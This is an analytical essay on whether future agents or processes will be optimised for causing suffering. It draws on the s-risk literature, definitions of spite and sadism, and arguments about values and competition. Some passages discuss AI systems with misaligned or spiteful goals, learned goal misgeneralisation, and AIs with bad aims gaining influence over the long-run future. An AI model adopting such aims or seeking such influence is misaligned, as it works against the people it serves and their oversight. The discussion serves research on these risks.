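# Will the future contain agents or processes optimised for causing harm?

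## What it means for an agent or process to be optimised for harm

Much of the harm that people do to one another and to animals is a side effect of pursuing something else, but some of it is deliberate. Torturers and vengeful rulers hurt people because they want them hurt, and extortionists hurt people because they gain from it. Researchers who study the long-run future ask whether it will contain agents or processes of this deliberate kind, and how much of the future they might shape compared with those that pursue good or neutral ends. The question belongs largely to the study of s-risks (suffering risks), which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) uses the term for risks of suffering that would exceed all present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

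Aiming matters because a search finds things that chance almost never does. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the future might be, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies. Yet aircraft are everywhere because engineers searched for the shapes that work, and natural selection found wings more than once. The essay uses this comparison to argue that people could reach an excellent future even if very few possible futures are excellent. The same reasoning applies to harmful goals. An agent that wanted only suffering would use all its resources to produce more of it, whereas an agent indifferent to suffering would cause only as much as its other projects happened to involve.

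In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman used the name "dolorium" for the extreme case, computing hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy. Shulman's default guess was that the best such hardware would produce as many units of pain per joule as the best hardware for pleasure would produce units of pleasure. Knutsson (2017) replies that nobody has said what these units are, which leaves the comparison without a clear meaning. Knutsson adds that the guess leaves out the cost of designing the hardware, which could be lower for pain. These objections weaken the comparison with pleasure. They apply much less to the more modest claim that matter arranged for suffering would contain far more of it than matter arranged for some other purpose, since that claim requires only a rough ranking.

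### Optimisers and the things they shape

An optimiser is an agent or process that searches among possible outcomes and steers towards those that score high on some criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a stricter definition from machine learning, under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through options, such as plans or outputs, for those that do well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

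The bottle cap example shows the difference between what an outside process shaped a thing to do and what the thing itself pursues, if anything. Roughly speaking, evolution shapes organisms to pass on their genes. Plants are not trying to do that or anything else. Humans do pursue goals, but few care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children.

Natural selection fits the strict definition badly because it stores no objective anywhere, but it fits a looser one. The essay *The ground of optimization* calls a system optimising if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. This definition does not require a mind, and any question about harmful *processes* as well as harmful agents needs something like it.

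Definitions based only on behaviour can attribute a goal to aimless behaviour, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* treats a chess program as an agent because it moves reliably towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays, without assuming that the program "wants" to win. This works for chess, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* describes a mouse that cannot reach some cheese. Since no strategy would get the mouse any closer, wandering at random does as well as the best possible strategy, and a behavioural definition may count the wandering as pursuit of the cheese. Mathematicians have no agreed alternative definition of a goal. *Math for AI safety (2026)*, which sets out the problem for them, observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. Knowing what something can do is therefore not enough to establish its purpose, and knowing what damage it does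 may not be enough either.

### Harm as an aim, a means and a side effect

Terminal harm is harm an agent wants for its own sake, either always or under some condition. Instrumental harm is harm an agent does deliberately as a means, for example to carry out a threat or weaken a rival. By-product harm results from the pursuit of something else, without anyone aiming at it.

Two thought experiments usually show whether harm is a by-product of an agent's plan, a means or an end. First, suppose the victim were somehow unhurt. The plan would still succeed if harm was only a by-product, but would fail if it relied on harm as a means or an end. Then suppose somebody offered the agent an equally easy way to get everything else it wanted without hurting anyone. An agent that used harm only as a means could accept, while one that wanted the harm itself would refuse, or accept and regret that nobody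 was hurt.

Baumann divides s-risks along similar lines. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to cause great suffering. The agents responsible either do not care about the suffering or would prefer a kinder method, but not enough to give up the efficiency. Baumann's examples include future economies that run on artificial minds capable of suffering, and detailed simulations of such minds for research or entertainment. In agential s-risks, an agent intends the harm, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for retribution, or as a threat in an escalating war. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be wild animals suffering hunger, disease and predation on many planets. If humans had carried the wildlife there, Baumann would call the result incidental.

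Questions about optimisation for harm concern agential s-risks, which cover both terminal and instrumental harm. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines these risks by intention, so they include conflicts in which AI systems create disvalue (whatever makes an outcome worse) as a tactic, although none of them wants it for its own sake.

The fit is imperfect in two places. First, Baumann classes painful experiments as incidental harm but describes the suffering in them as instrumental for gaining information. Most drug tests on animals would work just as well if the animals felt nothing, so the suffering is a by-product, whereas in a study of pain itself it is a means. Second, a selection process that rewards creatures for injuring their rivals looks natural because no agent need intend anything, but it belongs within the question because harm is part of what the process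 selects for. Baumann offers the whole scheme as informed guesses, and allows that future agents may have reasons for deliberate harm that nobody has yet thought of.

### Spite and sadism

There are two main kinds of terminal harm, which differ in what the agent wants to happen to the victim. One is spite, which Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* as a terminal preference for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. An agent might be spiteful towards everyone, towards those it thinks have wronged it, or towards members of some group. Any of these forms of spite changes how the agent values the outcome of a conflict. If an agent counts every point a rival loses as half a point gained, it counts a war in which each side loses ten points as a loss of only five, so it has less reason to settle.

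A spiteful preference concerns what an agent wants, but biologists use "spite" to mean behaviour that lowers the reproductive success of both the actor and another organism, whatever the motive. An organism with no preferences at all can be spiteful in this sense.

*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in a given context. This is broader than ordinary usage because the sadist need not enjoy anything. By this definition, someone is a sadist if they believe an enemy deserves to suffer, work to bring that suffering about and find the result fair, even if seeing it gives them no pleasure.

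Spite and sadism overlap, but each can occur without the other. Suppose a relative promises a dying collector to keep the collection together, then sells it off piece by piece out of malice after the collector's death. This frustrates the collector's preference but causes the collector no suffering. Conversely, a person can be sadistic without spite by wanting to cause pain to a partner who consents to it. In his companion essay *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler compares the difference to that between utilitarians who count satisfied preferences and those who count pleasant experiences. Most human acts that look spiteful probably involve both spite and sadism. Buhler's example is someone who makes a show of eating meat in front of a vegetarian to enjoy the vegetarian's distress. Read strictly, the definition of spite by Macé and colleagues excludes this person, because frustrating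 the preference is only a means to causing distress. Buhler proposes reading the definition loosely enough to include the case, which seems sensible.

Distinguishing spite from sadism matters in practice because spite may have a use that sadism does not obviously share. Buhler suggests that some spite may be worth having, since an agent known to be spiteful is harder to bully.

Either preference can be unconditional or conditional. An unconditional sadist wants more suffering no matter who bears it, while a conditional sadist wants it only for certain people, such as the guilty or the enemy. Conditional preferences are often milder, but the harm they cause depends on how often the agent believes the condition holds. A ruler who wants only traitors to suffer, but sees them everywhere, may do more damage than an indiscriminate sadist with less power. Conditional aims are also harder to detect,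 because the agent behaves well until the condition is met.

Wanting to kill people is different from wanting them to suffer. Sotala and Gloor, writing on superintelligent AI and suffering risks, note the common view that there are "fates worse than death", with prolonged torture as the extreme case. An agent that wanted every human dead would have achieved its goal once it had killed everyone, while an agent that wanted humans to suffer would have a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps to create more of them. Painless killing can satisfy spite, because most people want to live, but it doesn't satisfy sadism. So a hostile agent that would cause human extinction would not necessarily cause an s-risk.

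### Five cases

Factory farming is the standard example of by-product harm. Farmers once had to let chickens outdoors some of the time because birds that stayed inside developed vitamin D deficiencies. After chemists learned to synthesise vitamins, farmers could keep the birds indoors their whole lives. Antibiotics let farmers pack them closely, and *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* puts the space for an average chicken at about two thirds of a sheet of paper. These changes made chicken cheaper and did not require anyone to want the birds to suffer. A chicken that felt nothing would be just as profitable. If meat grown from cells became cheaper than meat from animals, the companies would have little reason to keep the animals.

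Deliberate harm is not necessarily larger in scale than unintended harm. According to DiGiovanni, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and the annual number had reached about 70 billion by 2020. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that the rise of factory farming caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. Even so, Baumann does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already come true, because it falls short of astronomical scale. A single institution can also cause both kinds of harm. DiGiovanni describes most of the suffering under slavery as something slaveholders permitted without intending it, but makes an exception for corporal punishment, which is instrumental harm when it is meant to force people to work.

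An extortionist threatens to hurt someone unless the victim pays. The extortionist would much rather get the money and hurt nobody, and carrying out the threat when the victim refuses usually leaves both sides worse off. So the harm is instrumental. In one respect, though, it is closer to terminal harm than to the factory farm. An effective threat must be of something the victim badly wants to avoid, and a clever extortionist will search for whatever that is. Baumann raises the possibility that the parties to an escalating war might threaten to bring about worst-case outcomes on purpose. If one of them carried out the threat, the victims would face an outcome that somebody had chosen because it was bad, even though nobody valued it.

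Whether a torturer who enjoys the work is a case of terminal harm depends on what the torturer enjoys. Buhler points out that a crowd at a bullfight may lack empathy for the bull and enjoy the spectacle without wanting the bull to suffer. A torturer could likewise enjoy the power or the exercise of a skill. Criminals who keep inventing elaborate torments for complete strangers, sometimes knowing that they will kill them shortly afterwards, are better evidence of sadism, because it is hard to find another motive for what they do. The torturer's employer may have different aims. A sadist employed by a state to extract a confession would be disappointed if the prisoner confessed at once, but the state would accept the confession because it uses the pain only as a means.

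Whether a judge who wants the guilty to suffer is optimising for harm depends on the judge's reason. A judge who passes harsh sentences to deter other criminals is using harm as a means, and would shorten the sentences if shorter ones deterred just as well. A judge who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, a view called retributivism, wants them to suffer for its own sake, provided they are guilty. Macé and colleagues class an intrinsic wish to harm wrongdoers as a form of spite, and explicitly exclude punishment for instrumental reasons. The retributive judge is also a sadist by Buhler's definition.

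Many people would find it odd to call a conscientious judge a sadist, and they have a point. The judge may wish the crime had never happened and may want no more suffering than the offence calls for, whereas a sadist in the everyday sense would be glad of another defendant. But the broad definition covers both the judge and the torturer because both count some suffering as a gain, so neither would want to remove it even if doing so had no other downside.

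The virus is the only case that involves no mind. Suppose that strains which destroy more of the host's tissue also make more copies of themselves and reach more hosts. Selection then favours the destructive strains, and over generations the result can look designed to kill. But the virus, like the bottle cap, does not search for anything. Selection does the searching, and it favours spread, so it would have favoured a milder strain just as readily if that strain had spread faster. Whether harm plays any part in what selection favours depends on the details. If the illness merely accompanies the copying, it is a by-product. If a symptom such as coughing carries the virus to its next host, the damage helps the virus spread, much as harm is useful to the extortionist, except that nobody intends it.

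Selection can also reward harm directly. A breeder of fighting dogs who keeps the animals that injure their opponents most is running a process optimised for harm in the full sense, even if the breeder cares only about the prize money. This does not show that the dogs want to cause harm. Hubinger and colleagues describe an imaginary AI system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour in those mazes would look the same either way. A dog that often injures other dogs might likewise be seeking food or its owner's approval, or be afraid. Buhler doubts that even a cat toying with a bird is a sadist, because the cat would have to understand that the bird is suffering and value that suffering in particular. But he also suspects that human sadism began as a slight drift away from motives like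 these, in which suffering accompanied what the creature wanted. If so, a process that rewards harmful behaviour, whatever the motive, can sometimes produce a creature that wants the harm itself.

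## The argument that people seek good for its own sake and rarely seek harm

Minds that want harm for its own sake can arise, but optimists about the long-run future expect them to stay rare and to control very little. Their main argument is that people often seek good as an end in itself but rarely seek harm that way. Someone who has a root canal, for example, wants to save the tooth and would gladly skip the pain. In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill applies this reasoning to eutopia, the best possible future, and anti-eutopia, the worst. He grants that anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good. But people try to bring about good things every day, while it takes a rather contrived story to explain why anyone would devote a civilisation's resources to making everything as bad as possible. MacAskill thinks eutopia's greater likelihood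 outweighs anti-eutopia's greater badness, which gives him some reason to expect the future to be good.

In an interview about the book with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he helped to found, MacAskill asked how many people in history have been "effective anti-altruists", meaning people who love suffering as an ideal and work to produce as much of it as they can. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that to get along with one another, such people would have to confine their sadism to outsiders. This would hinder people who want to harm everyone, but not people who want to harm a shared enemy.

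Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Agents often pursue good things because they are good.
2. They rarely pursue bad things because they are bad, so most harm is a by-product.
3. As agents grow more powerful, they get more of what they want.
4. Futures optimised for good are therefore likelier than futures optimised for harm.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion more abstractly in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They separate self-regarding preferences, which depend on how an outcome affects the agent, from other-regarding preferences, which the agent would hold even without being affected. Other-regarding preferences can be hostile as well as kind. A soldier who wants the enemy dead in order to take their land has a self-regarding preference, but if he came to hate the enemy and wanted them to suffer even when he had nothing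 to gain, that preference would be other-regarding.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz then compare the other-regarding preferences of whoever controls the future with those that people today would hold after long and careful reflection. They call the two sets parallel if they agree, orthogonal if future agents care about things that people today would find neutral, and anti-parallel if future agents see value exactly where people today would see disvalue. They think that parallel and orthogonal preferences are both likely, and that a large share of anti-parallel ones is fairly unlikely.

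### Wanting suffering under another name

The evidence about present-day motives is mostly common observation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most people would prefer, other things equal, that all humans and animals were happy, and that fewer have an equally general preference for suffering. They add that societies ban some ways of hurting others but do not ban helping. This point is weaker than it looks, since a society full of people who wanted to hurt one another would need such laws even more. The bans do suggest that people who act on cruel wishes will risk punishment for as long as the laws last. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that the balance of human wishes is hard to quantify.

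People who make this argument also attribute most of the suffering that humans cause today to indifference or laziness. Factory farming is the obvious example, but *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Jacy, 2022) points out that it can support opposite conclusions. If nobody intends farmed animals to suffer, that is some evidence that people want good more than bad. It is also evidence that intentions matter less than one might hope, and perhaps less than they used to, because factory farming is new. Alternatively, one could call the suffering intentional because humans are able to end it and choose not to. This stretches the word, because the industry has no use for the pain, however much blame it deserves for causing it.

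A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on what "good" and "bad" mean. A retributivist who wants a murderer to suffer sees the suffering as justice and wants it because it is good. A zealot may feel the same about the torment of heretics. If "good" means whatever the agent considers good, both are pursuing good for its own sake. The claim that people rarely pursue bad things because they are bad then comes close to being true by definition, since hardly anyone pursues something because they consider it bad. We can't infer from it how much suffering people want. For the claim to be relevant to the future, "bad" has to mean something like suffering, whatever the agent calls it.

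Read that way, the claim has many more exceptions. Jacy lists revenge, justice, religion and pure sadism among the reasons a spacefaring civilisation might inflict suffering, and notes that people have committed many atrocities with purportedly good intentions. Vengeance and fanaticism have been too common in history to attribute to a few psychopaths.

Optimists can reply that these wishes are conditional. The retributivist wants the guilty to suffer but usually wants happiness for friends, children and most strangers, so the sum of that person's wishes may still be strongly positive. This reply is good when the punishment has to fit the offence, but poor for people who believe in endless punishment, because the suffering they want has no natural limit. Still, far more human wishes about other people seem to favour their happiness than their suffering, even when wishes for revenge and just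 deserts are counted as wishes for suffering. But the gap is narrower than MacAskill's question about anti-altruists makes it look.

### Who gets more of what they want

Growing power makes all aims easier to achieve. Someone who wanted to help a badly injured stranger once had to carry the stranger home and nurse them. Now, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz note, they can phone for an ambulance. Better tools, most obviously weapons of mass destruction, have also made it easier to act on hatred. So growing power favours good over harm only if the people who have it want roughly what people in general want.

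People may also fail to get what they want. Corporations and governments develop incentives of their own, which Jacy offers as a reason to doubt that human intentions will shape the future at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a version of this worry, but they expect future agents to have better ways of settling disagreements and achieving what they want. Where that fails, they expect outcomes to be unrelated to what anyone values rather than opposed to it. This is reasonable as a claim about harmful aims, because an institution that its members no longer control has no special reason to make anyone suffer, though it may also have no special reason to avoid doing so.

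Rulers are a bigger problem for this argument. MacAskill asked 80,000 Hours to imagine second-century Rome, where the elite loved watching people being disembowelled in the Colosseum, about to develop some immensely powerful technology. He would worry about a Nero or a Caligula getting advanced AI even if the AI stayed under human control. He guesses that no one in history has taken power and then immediately hired moral philosophers and other advisers to try to change their own ideology, whereas many have tried to make their ideology permanent.

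Dictators are also not a random sample of the population, since narcissists seem keener than most people to hold power. Decades of unchecked rule might make anyone worse, and life extension or copying minds into computers could remove the limit that death has so far placed on every tyranny. Handing over power at regular intervals would not remove the danger. If each new ruler had only a 1% chance of being a sadist, the chance of at least one sadist in a hundred rulers would be about 63%, and one would be enough if that ruler could abolish the succession.

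Most tyrants want security, obedience and monuments rather than suffering for its own sake, and a large part of the harm they do is a means to those ends. A ruler who covered a thousand planets with shrines to himself would waste nearly everything of value without building an anti-eutopia. Concentrated power more reliably weakens one of the optimists' better arguments. MacAskill describes a world in which one group plans to create workers to build great monuments, and another group, which cares about the workers, strikes a deal to keep them happy. In a very rich society such deals would take only a small share of resources, so a modest amount of altruism could improve a mostly indifferent world. But Forethought points out that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right moral views. Under a single indifferent ruler, nobody who cared about the workers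 would have anything to offer in exchange for better treatment of them.

People who became rich enough might end up spending most of their money on others, because they can enjoy only so many houses but can always find another stranger to help. The behaviour of billionaires gives this idea little support. Forethought estimates that they hold around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. It concludes more generally that most resources will go towards whichever preferences are slowest to be satiated. These need not be altruistic, since someone might want more and more galaxies as collector's items.

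The same reasoning applies to harmful preferences. A man who wants revenge on one rival has no further use for wealth once the rival is ruined, but someone who wants all the enemies of the faith to suffer as much as possible could find a use for every extra galaxy. So the harmful preferences that matter most in a very rich future may be a small, unusual subset of the ones people have today.

### Whether later agents will share present values

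Agents living millions of years from now may differ from present-day humans more than any tyrant does. Brauner and Grosse-Holz distinguish agents that care about moral reflection from those that don't. Those that care should be better at it than people are today, because they will probably be more intelligent, have more time and more philosophy to draw on, and know more of the relevant facts. They might also have machines that let one being sample another's experiences. Their values should tend towards those that people today would reach if they could reflect under the same conditions.

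Future agents might not care about reflection, perhaps because humans lose control to an AI or because values drift at random. In that case, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect orthogonal preferences, because the space of possible preferences is vast and exactly opposed preferences make up very little of it. Their example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as humans have no particular aversion to paperclips.

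If an agent's values are represented as a direction in a space with one dimension for each independent thing to care about, the cosine of the angle between two agents' values measures how closely they align. It is 1 if the directions are parallel, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are anti-parallel. For two directions picked at random in *n* dimensions, the cosine averages zero and typically differs from zero by only about 1/√*n*, which would be 0.01 if there were 10,000 things to care about. So random drift would almost never produce agents who wanted either the same things as people today or the opposite. Drift of this kind gives good no advantage over harm, so any advantage has to come from the values that agents inherit or reach by reflecting.

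An agent can also aim at harm without having values nearly opposite to those of humans. One that agreed with present-day humans about nearly everything, but also wanted traitors tortured for as long as possible, would have values almost parallel to theirs. And counting possible preferences is informative only if they are about equally likely to arise, which is doubtful for minds descended from humans. Such minds would start out caring about how others feel, so they would have to change less to want an enemy to suffer than would an agent that cared only about paperclips and had no interest in anyone's feelings.

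Deliberate changes to the mind could greatly change people's values. Suppose people edit their brains to feel less anxiety, and the edit also makes them more impulsive. These more impulsive people would then choose the next edit. A government might likewise engineer its citizens to conform and find that this also made them suspicious of outsiders. Suspicious people would then design the next generation. Every step could look sensible to the people taking it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that digital minds could drift especially far and fast, since they would lack the shared brain structure that keeps human cultures alike in some respects.

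Some people conclude from this that nobody can say anything useful about the aims of agents so far in the future. A forecaster in 1600 would have had little chance of predicting the effects of fossil-fuelled machines. This is an equally good reason for low confidence in the optimists' conclusion and in pessimism.

Reflection may be a weaker safeguard than Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope. Forethought compares people who broadly agree today to two walkers who set off from the same spot and must still be close together after ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles. Many people might also refuse to act on the conclusions of a wiser version of themselves if it seemed alien to them. Competition may also favour some values over others for reasons unrelated to reflection.

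Past moral progress offers only limited comfort. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that nobody should be very confident that a society with modern technology would have banned slavery. He noted that the Netherlands, in some sense the first modern economy, had almost no abolitionist movement, and petitions there got hardly any signatures. He thinks present-day morality could look very different if the Industrial Revolution had begun there. Roman audiences are a more direct warning, because they enjoyed cruelty itself rather than just tolerating it for cheap labour.

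These doubts weaken the hope that later agents will find and pursue what is best, but they give much less reason to think those agents will want suffering. People who reflect on their values in different ways will probably end up with different ideas of a good life, and each may consider most of what the others build worthless. But few are likely to conclude that suffering is good in itself.

### How kind intentions can leave a bad future

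Agents who aim at harm will probably be rarer than agents who aim at good, but the future may still not be good on balance, because most resources may go to neither purpose. MacAskill offers the comparison between eutopia and anti-eutopia only as a way to make some progress on a hard question. He told 80,000 Hours that in an enormous number of possible futures humanity loses almost all its potential, and that those futures are close to zero in value, perhaps slightly good or slightly bad. Whether the future is good on balance depends heavily on whether he is right about their value. What happens to most sentient beings in those futures would be a side effect of something else, and such effects can be very large.

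Baumann's case of humans carrying wildlife to other planets is an example, since the people responsible need not be cruel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the example of conservationists, who want to preserve ecosystems and have no wish for wild animals to suffer. Their preferences are orthogonal to those of people who want to reduce wild animal suffering, yet the two groups may disagree about whether a habitat should be destroyed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that such disagreements leave plenty of room for compromise, for instance by altering animals so that they suffer less while the ecosystem survives. There would be no such room if the conservationists wanted the animals to suffer.

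Artificial minds could be a larger problem. MacAskill notes that the law treats AI systems as property, and by default will continue to even if they come to have feelings. Forethought adds that purely self-interested people could create digital servants with bad lives, and that the designers could make them never complain. Much past progress against cruelty and subjugation happened because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens cannot do these things, nor could a mind built to be content with servitude. Someone in 1920 who looked back at the abolition of slavery and predicted steady moral progress would not have foreseen factory farming on its present scale.

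Good outcomes may also be harder to produce than bad ones. Many people think that an excellent future needs several things, such as freedom, knowledge, love and variety, and that a world missing any one of them would lose much of its value. Severe pain is terrible on its own. If so, well-meaning agents who get some details wrong could miss most of the possible good and still cause a lot of suffering.

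Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* makes the related case that the best futures are a narrow target, which societies are unlikely to reach without deliberately trying. When MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future*, he thought the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10% and then settled on 5–10%. These estimates are all low but positive. Jacy is more pessimistic, and finds that different ways of adding up the arguments on both sides almost never give a highly positive total.

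Brauner and Grosse-Holz respond to the worry about side effects by distinguishing sentient tools, which agents would create to do a job, from minds that agents would create to feel as good or as bad as possible. Any feelings the tools had would be incidental to their work, so the tools would probably produce far less happiness or suffering from the same resources. In humans, for example, about 20% of energy goes to the brain, only a fraction of that supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of that experience is intense. Minds made for bliss might therefore be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing happiness. If so, a small amount of deliberate benevolence could outweigh the suffering caused by a large amount of indifference.

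The strength of this answer depends on how efficiently minds made for bliss would produce happiness. Suppose a civilisation uses 99% of its resources for sentient tools, which produce one unit of suffering per percentage point, and the last 1% for minds made for bliss, which produce 1,000 units of happiness. Happiness then exceeds suffering by 1,000 units to 99, so the future is good by this measure. If the minds made for bliss produced only ten times as much feeling per percentage point as the tools, there would be 10 units of happiness, and suffering would dominate. On some moral views, happiness and suffering cannot be added up this way, because no amount of bliss can make up for extreme suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that space colonisation may be bad on strongly suffering-focused views. They claim that it is good on a majority of views that judge outcomes by welfare, but not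 an overwhelming majority.

Anyone who wanted suffering could produce it just as efficiently. In the earlier case, where purpose-made minds are a thousand times as efficient, sadists or fanatics might control a further 1% of resources, taken from the share that went to tools. If agony takes the same resources to produce as bliss, they would cancel out all the happiness, leaving the suffering of the tools. If they controlled only 0.1%, they would add 100 units of suffering, slightly more than all the tools together.

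## What long-run competition selects for

The share of the future that sadists or fanatics would control depends partly on how well they compete with everyone else. A group with a tiny share of the world's resources could end up with nearly all of them if it grew faster than its rivals for long enough. Many people expect competition to reward ruthlessness, as it often has in nature. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mothers will mate again sooner, and a gene that made males kind to all cubs would probably soon die out. If competition always worked this way, the kind intentions that most people have today would have little effect in the long run.

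### Why selection might favour patience

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that selection need not reward selfishness once agents can plan far ahead. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people, and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first spent everything on making people happy right away, the second would take over planet after planet. The first would do better to gather resources and defend itself, as its rival does, and create the happy people later. Both agents have the same reasons to survive and expand, so neither agent's ultimate goal gives it an advantage.

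According to Christiano, evolution on Earth went differently because animals don't plan this way. Rabbits don't breed to influence the world ten thousand years from now, so selection favoured animals whose immediate drives happened to make them multiply. Parents also couldn't choose their children's values. Organisations have a similar problem. A charitable foundation has to hire people to expand, and over the years its aims slip back towards those of the people it can hire. Machines that passed on their values exactly would not have this problem.

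Among such agents, Christiano expected selection to favour patience. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually own more of the wealth. People who care how their country will be governed in a century will use their political influence to shape that, while others use theirs on this year's disputes. Over a thousand years, influence would pass to those who had cared about the distant future.

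However, patience is compatible with any aim, including a cruel one. Christiano's optimism also depended on his claim that people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic. He guessed that, by his own values, a future shaped by everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admitted that he was generalising mainly from academics and intellectuals. This is a serious weakness, because religious and political fanatics also care a great deal about the distant future.

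### How a group's share changes

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examines Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, a formula from evolutionary game theory:

*dxᵢ/dt* = *xᵢ* (*fᵢ* − *f̄*)

Here *xᵢ* is the share of the population that belongs to group *i*, *fᵢ* is the group's growth rate, and *f̄* is the average growth rate, weighted by each group's share. A group's share rises when the group grows faster than average and falls when it grows more slowly. Growth can come from having children or from winning converts. The equation can also track influence if we give more weight to people who have more of it.

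The average cancels out when we use the equation to compare two groups. After *t* steps, the ratio of the first group's share to the second's has changed by a factor of *e* to the power (*f₁* − *f₂*)*t*. If the growth rates stay constant, even a small gap between them will eventually outweigh any head start.

Patient altruists may take longer to spread than one would guess. Crawford considers altruists who start at 1% of the population and have a growth rate of 1.1, against 1 for everyone else, and mistakenly states that they reach 5% within 7 steps. For that, the ratio of altruists to others has to rise from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of about 5.2. The equation gives 16.5 steps, or 17.3 if growth compounds once per step, and after 7 steps the altruists make up only about 2%. Crawford's figures for a growth rate of 1.5 are roughly right, with the altruists at about 10% after 5 steps and 60% after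 10.

The same arithmetic can be applied to malice, though Crawford does not do this and the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a malicious group spends part of its income on hurting people now, and so grows 2 percentage points per step more slowly than its rivals. Its size relative to theirs halves about every 35 steps (ln 2 ÷ 0.02), and after 350 steps it has fallen to about a thousandth of its starting value. Selection therefore removes this group. It does not remove a second malicious group that invests everything and plans to start hurting people only when no rival can threaten it, because that group grows as fast as its rivals.

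Many malicious people could not wait. Someone who wants revenge on a living enemy can't postpone it for centuries, and someone who hurts people for the thrill wants the thrill now. A fanatic who wants heretics to suffer in every future age has more reason to be patient. Waiting is still risky, because a group of such fanatics would have to pass on its hatred intact while behaving well for a long time. Patience also gives the group no advantage over patient altruists, because if both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same.

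### When fanatics grow faster

Crawford's main model drops the assumption that patient groups grow equally fast. Patient altruists start at 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5. A group of fanatics starts at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The equation then gives these shares:

| Steps | Patient altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
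| 5 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 8.4 | 20.1% | 50.0% | 29.8% |
| 15 | 5.2% | 94.5% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.01% |

For the first few steps, this looks like the future Christiano hoped for, in which altruists multiply at the expense of people who care little about the long run. The altruists' share peaks at about 20%, then falls once there are enough fanatics to push the average growth rate above the altruists' rate of 1.5. If there were a tenth as many fanatics at the start, they would still overtake the altruists, only about eight steps later.

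The growth rates are invented, and Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to outgrow altruists indefinitely, though he thinks altruists are no more likely to outgrow every fanatical group indefinitely. In another version of the model, altruists start at 5% and grow at a steady rate of 1.5. They face ten fanatical groups, which take turns growing at a rate of 2 while the other nine have a rate of 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but the altruists come to outnumber them because each fanatical group averages only 0.92. Movements that surge in a crisis and then collapse could therefore be less of a threat than they seem while they are surging.

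The outcome depends on how fast each group grows over the long run, and there is little evidence about this. Altruists may reason better and be more willing to compromise, which should help them get what they want. Crawford also thinks they are currently closer to the forefront of technology. But fanatics recruit well in frightened societies, and they can seize power by methods that altruists would refuse to use. Altruists may also hesitate to act drastically because they worry about unforeseen consequences and moral mistakes. People with no interest in the distant future might have fewer such worries, and could change it greatly by reshaping institutions for their own short-term benefit. Crawford concludes that nobody can assign well-founded probabilities here, and so criticises Christiano's confidence without predicting that fanatics will win.

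A model with constant growth rates also assumes that some groups are simply better competitors than others. Real contests can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The winner may also depend on the setting. For example, a group that spreads fastest during a war may do badly in the peace that follows.

### Copying a rival's methods

The replicator equation does not explain why one group would grow faster than another. If fanatics discovered a better way of gaining power, altruists might be able to copy it. Christiano develops this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that the humans can decide later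 how to use it, because they don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

Suppose AIs with bad aims control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, whose argument Christiano builds on, imagined the humans dividing into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AIs. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AIs, so humans should keep 99% of the total. If the AIs make money by trading shares, for instance, an AI that works for people can make the same trades and give them the profits.

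This reasoning applies equally to human sadists. If a sadist finds a clever way to get rich, other people can use it too. Small groups may even be at a disadvantage, because some strategies work only for large ones. One way to gain influence is to cooperate with people who share one's values, and Christiano points out that a majority can copy a minority that does this, but a minority can't copy a majority. If few people want suffering for its own sake, those who do will have few natural allies. The majority may not need to copy their strategies, since it can often stop them.

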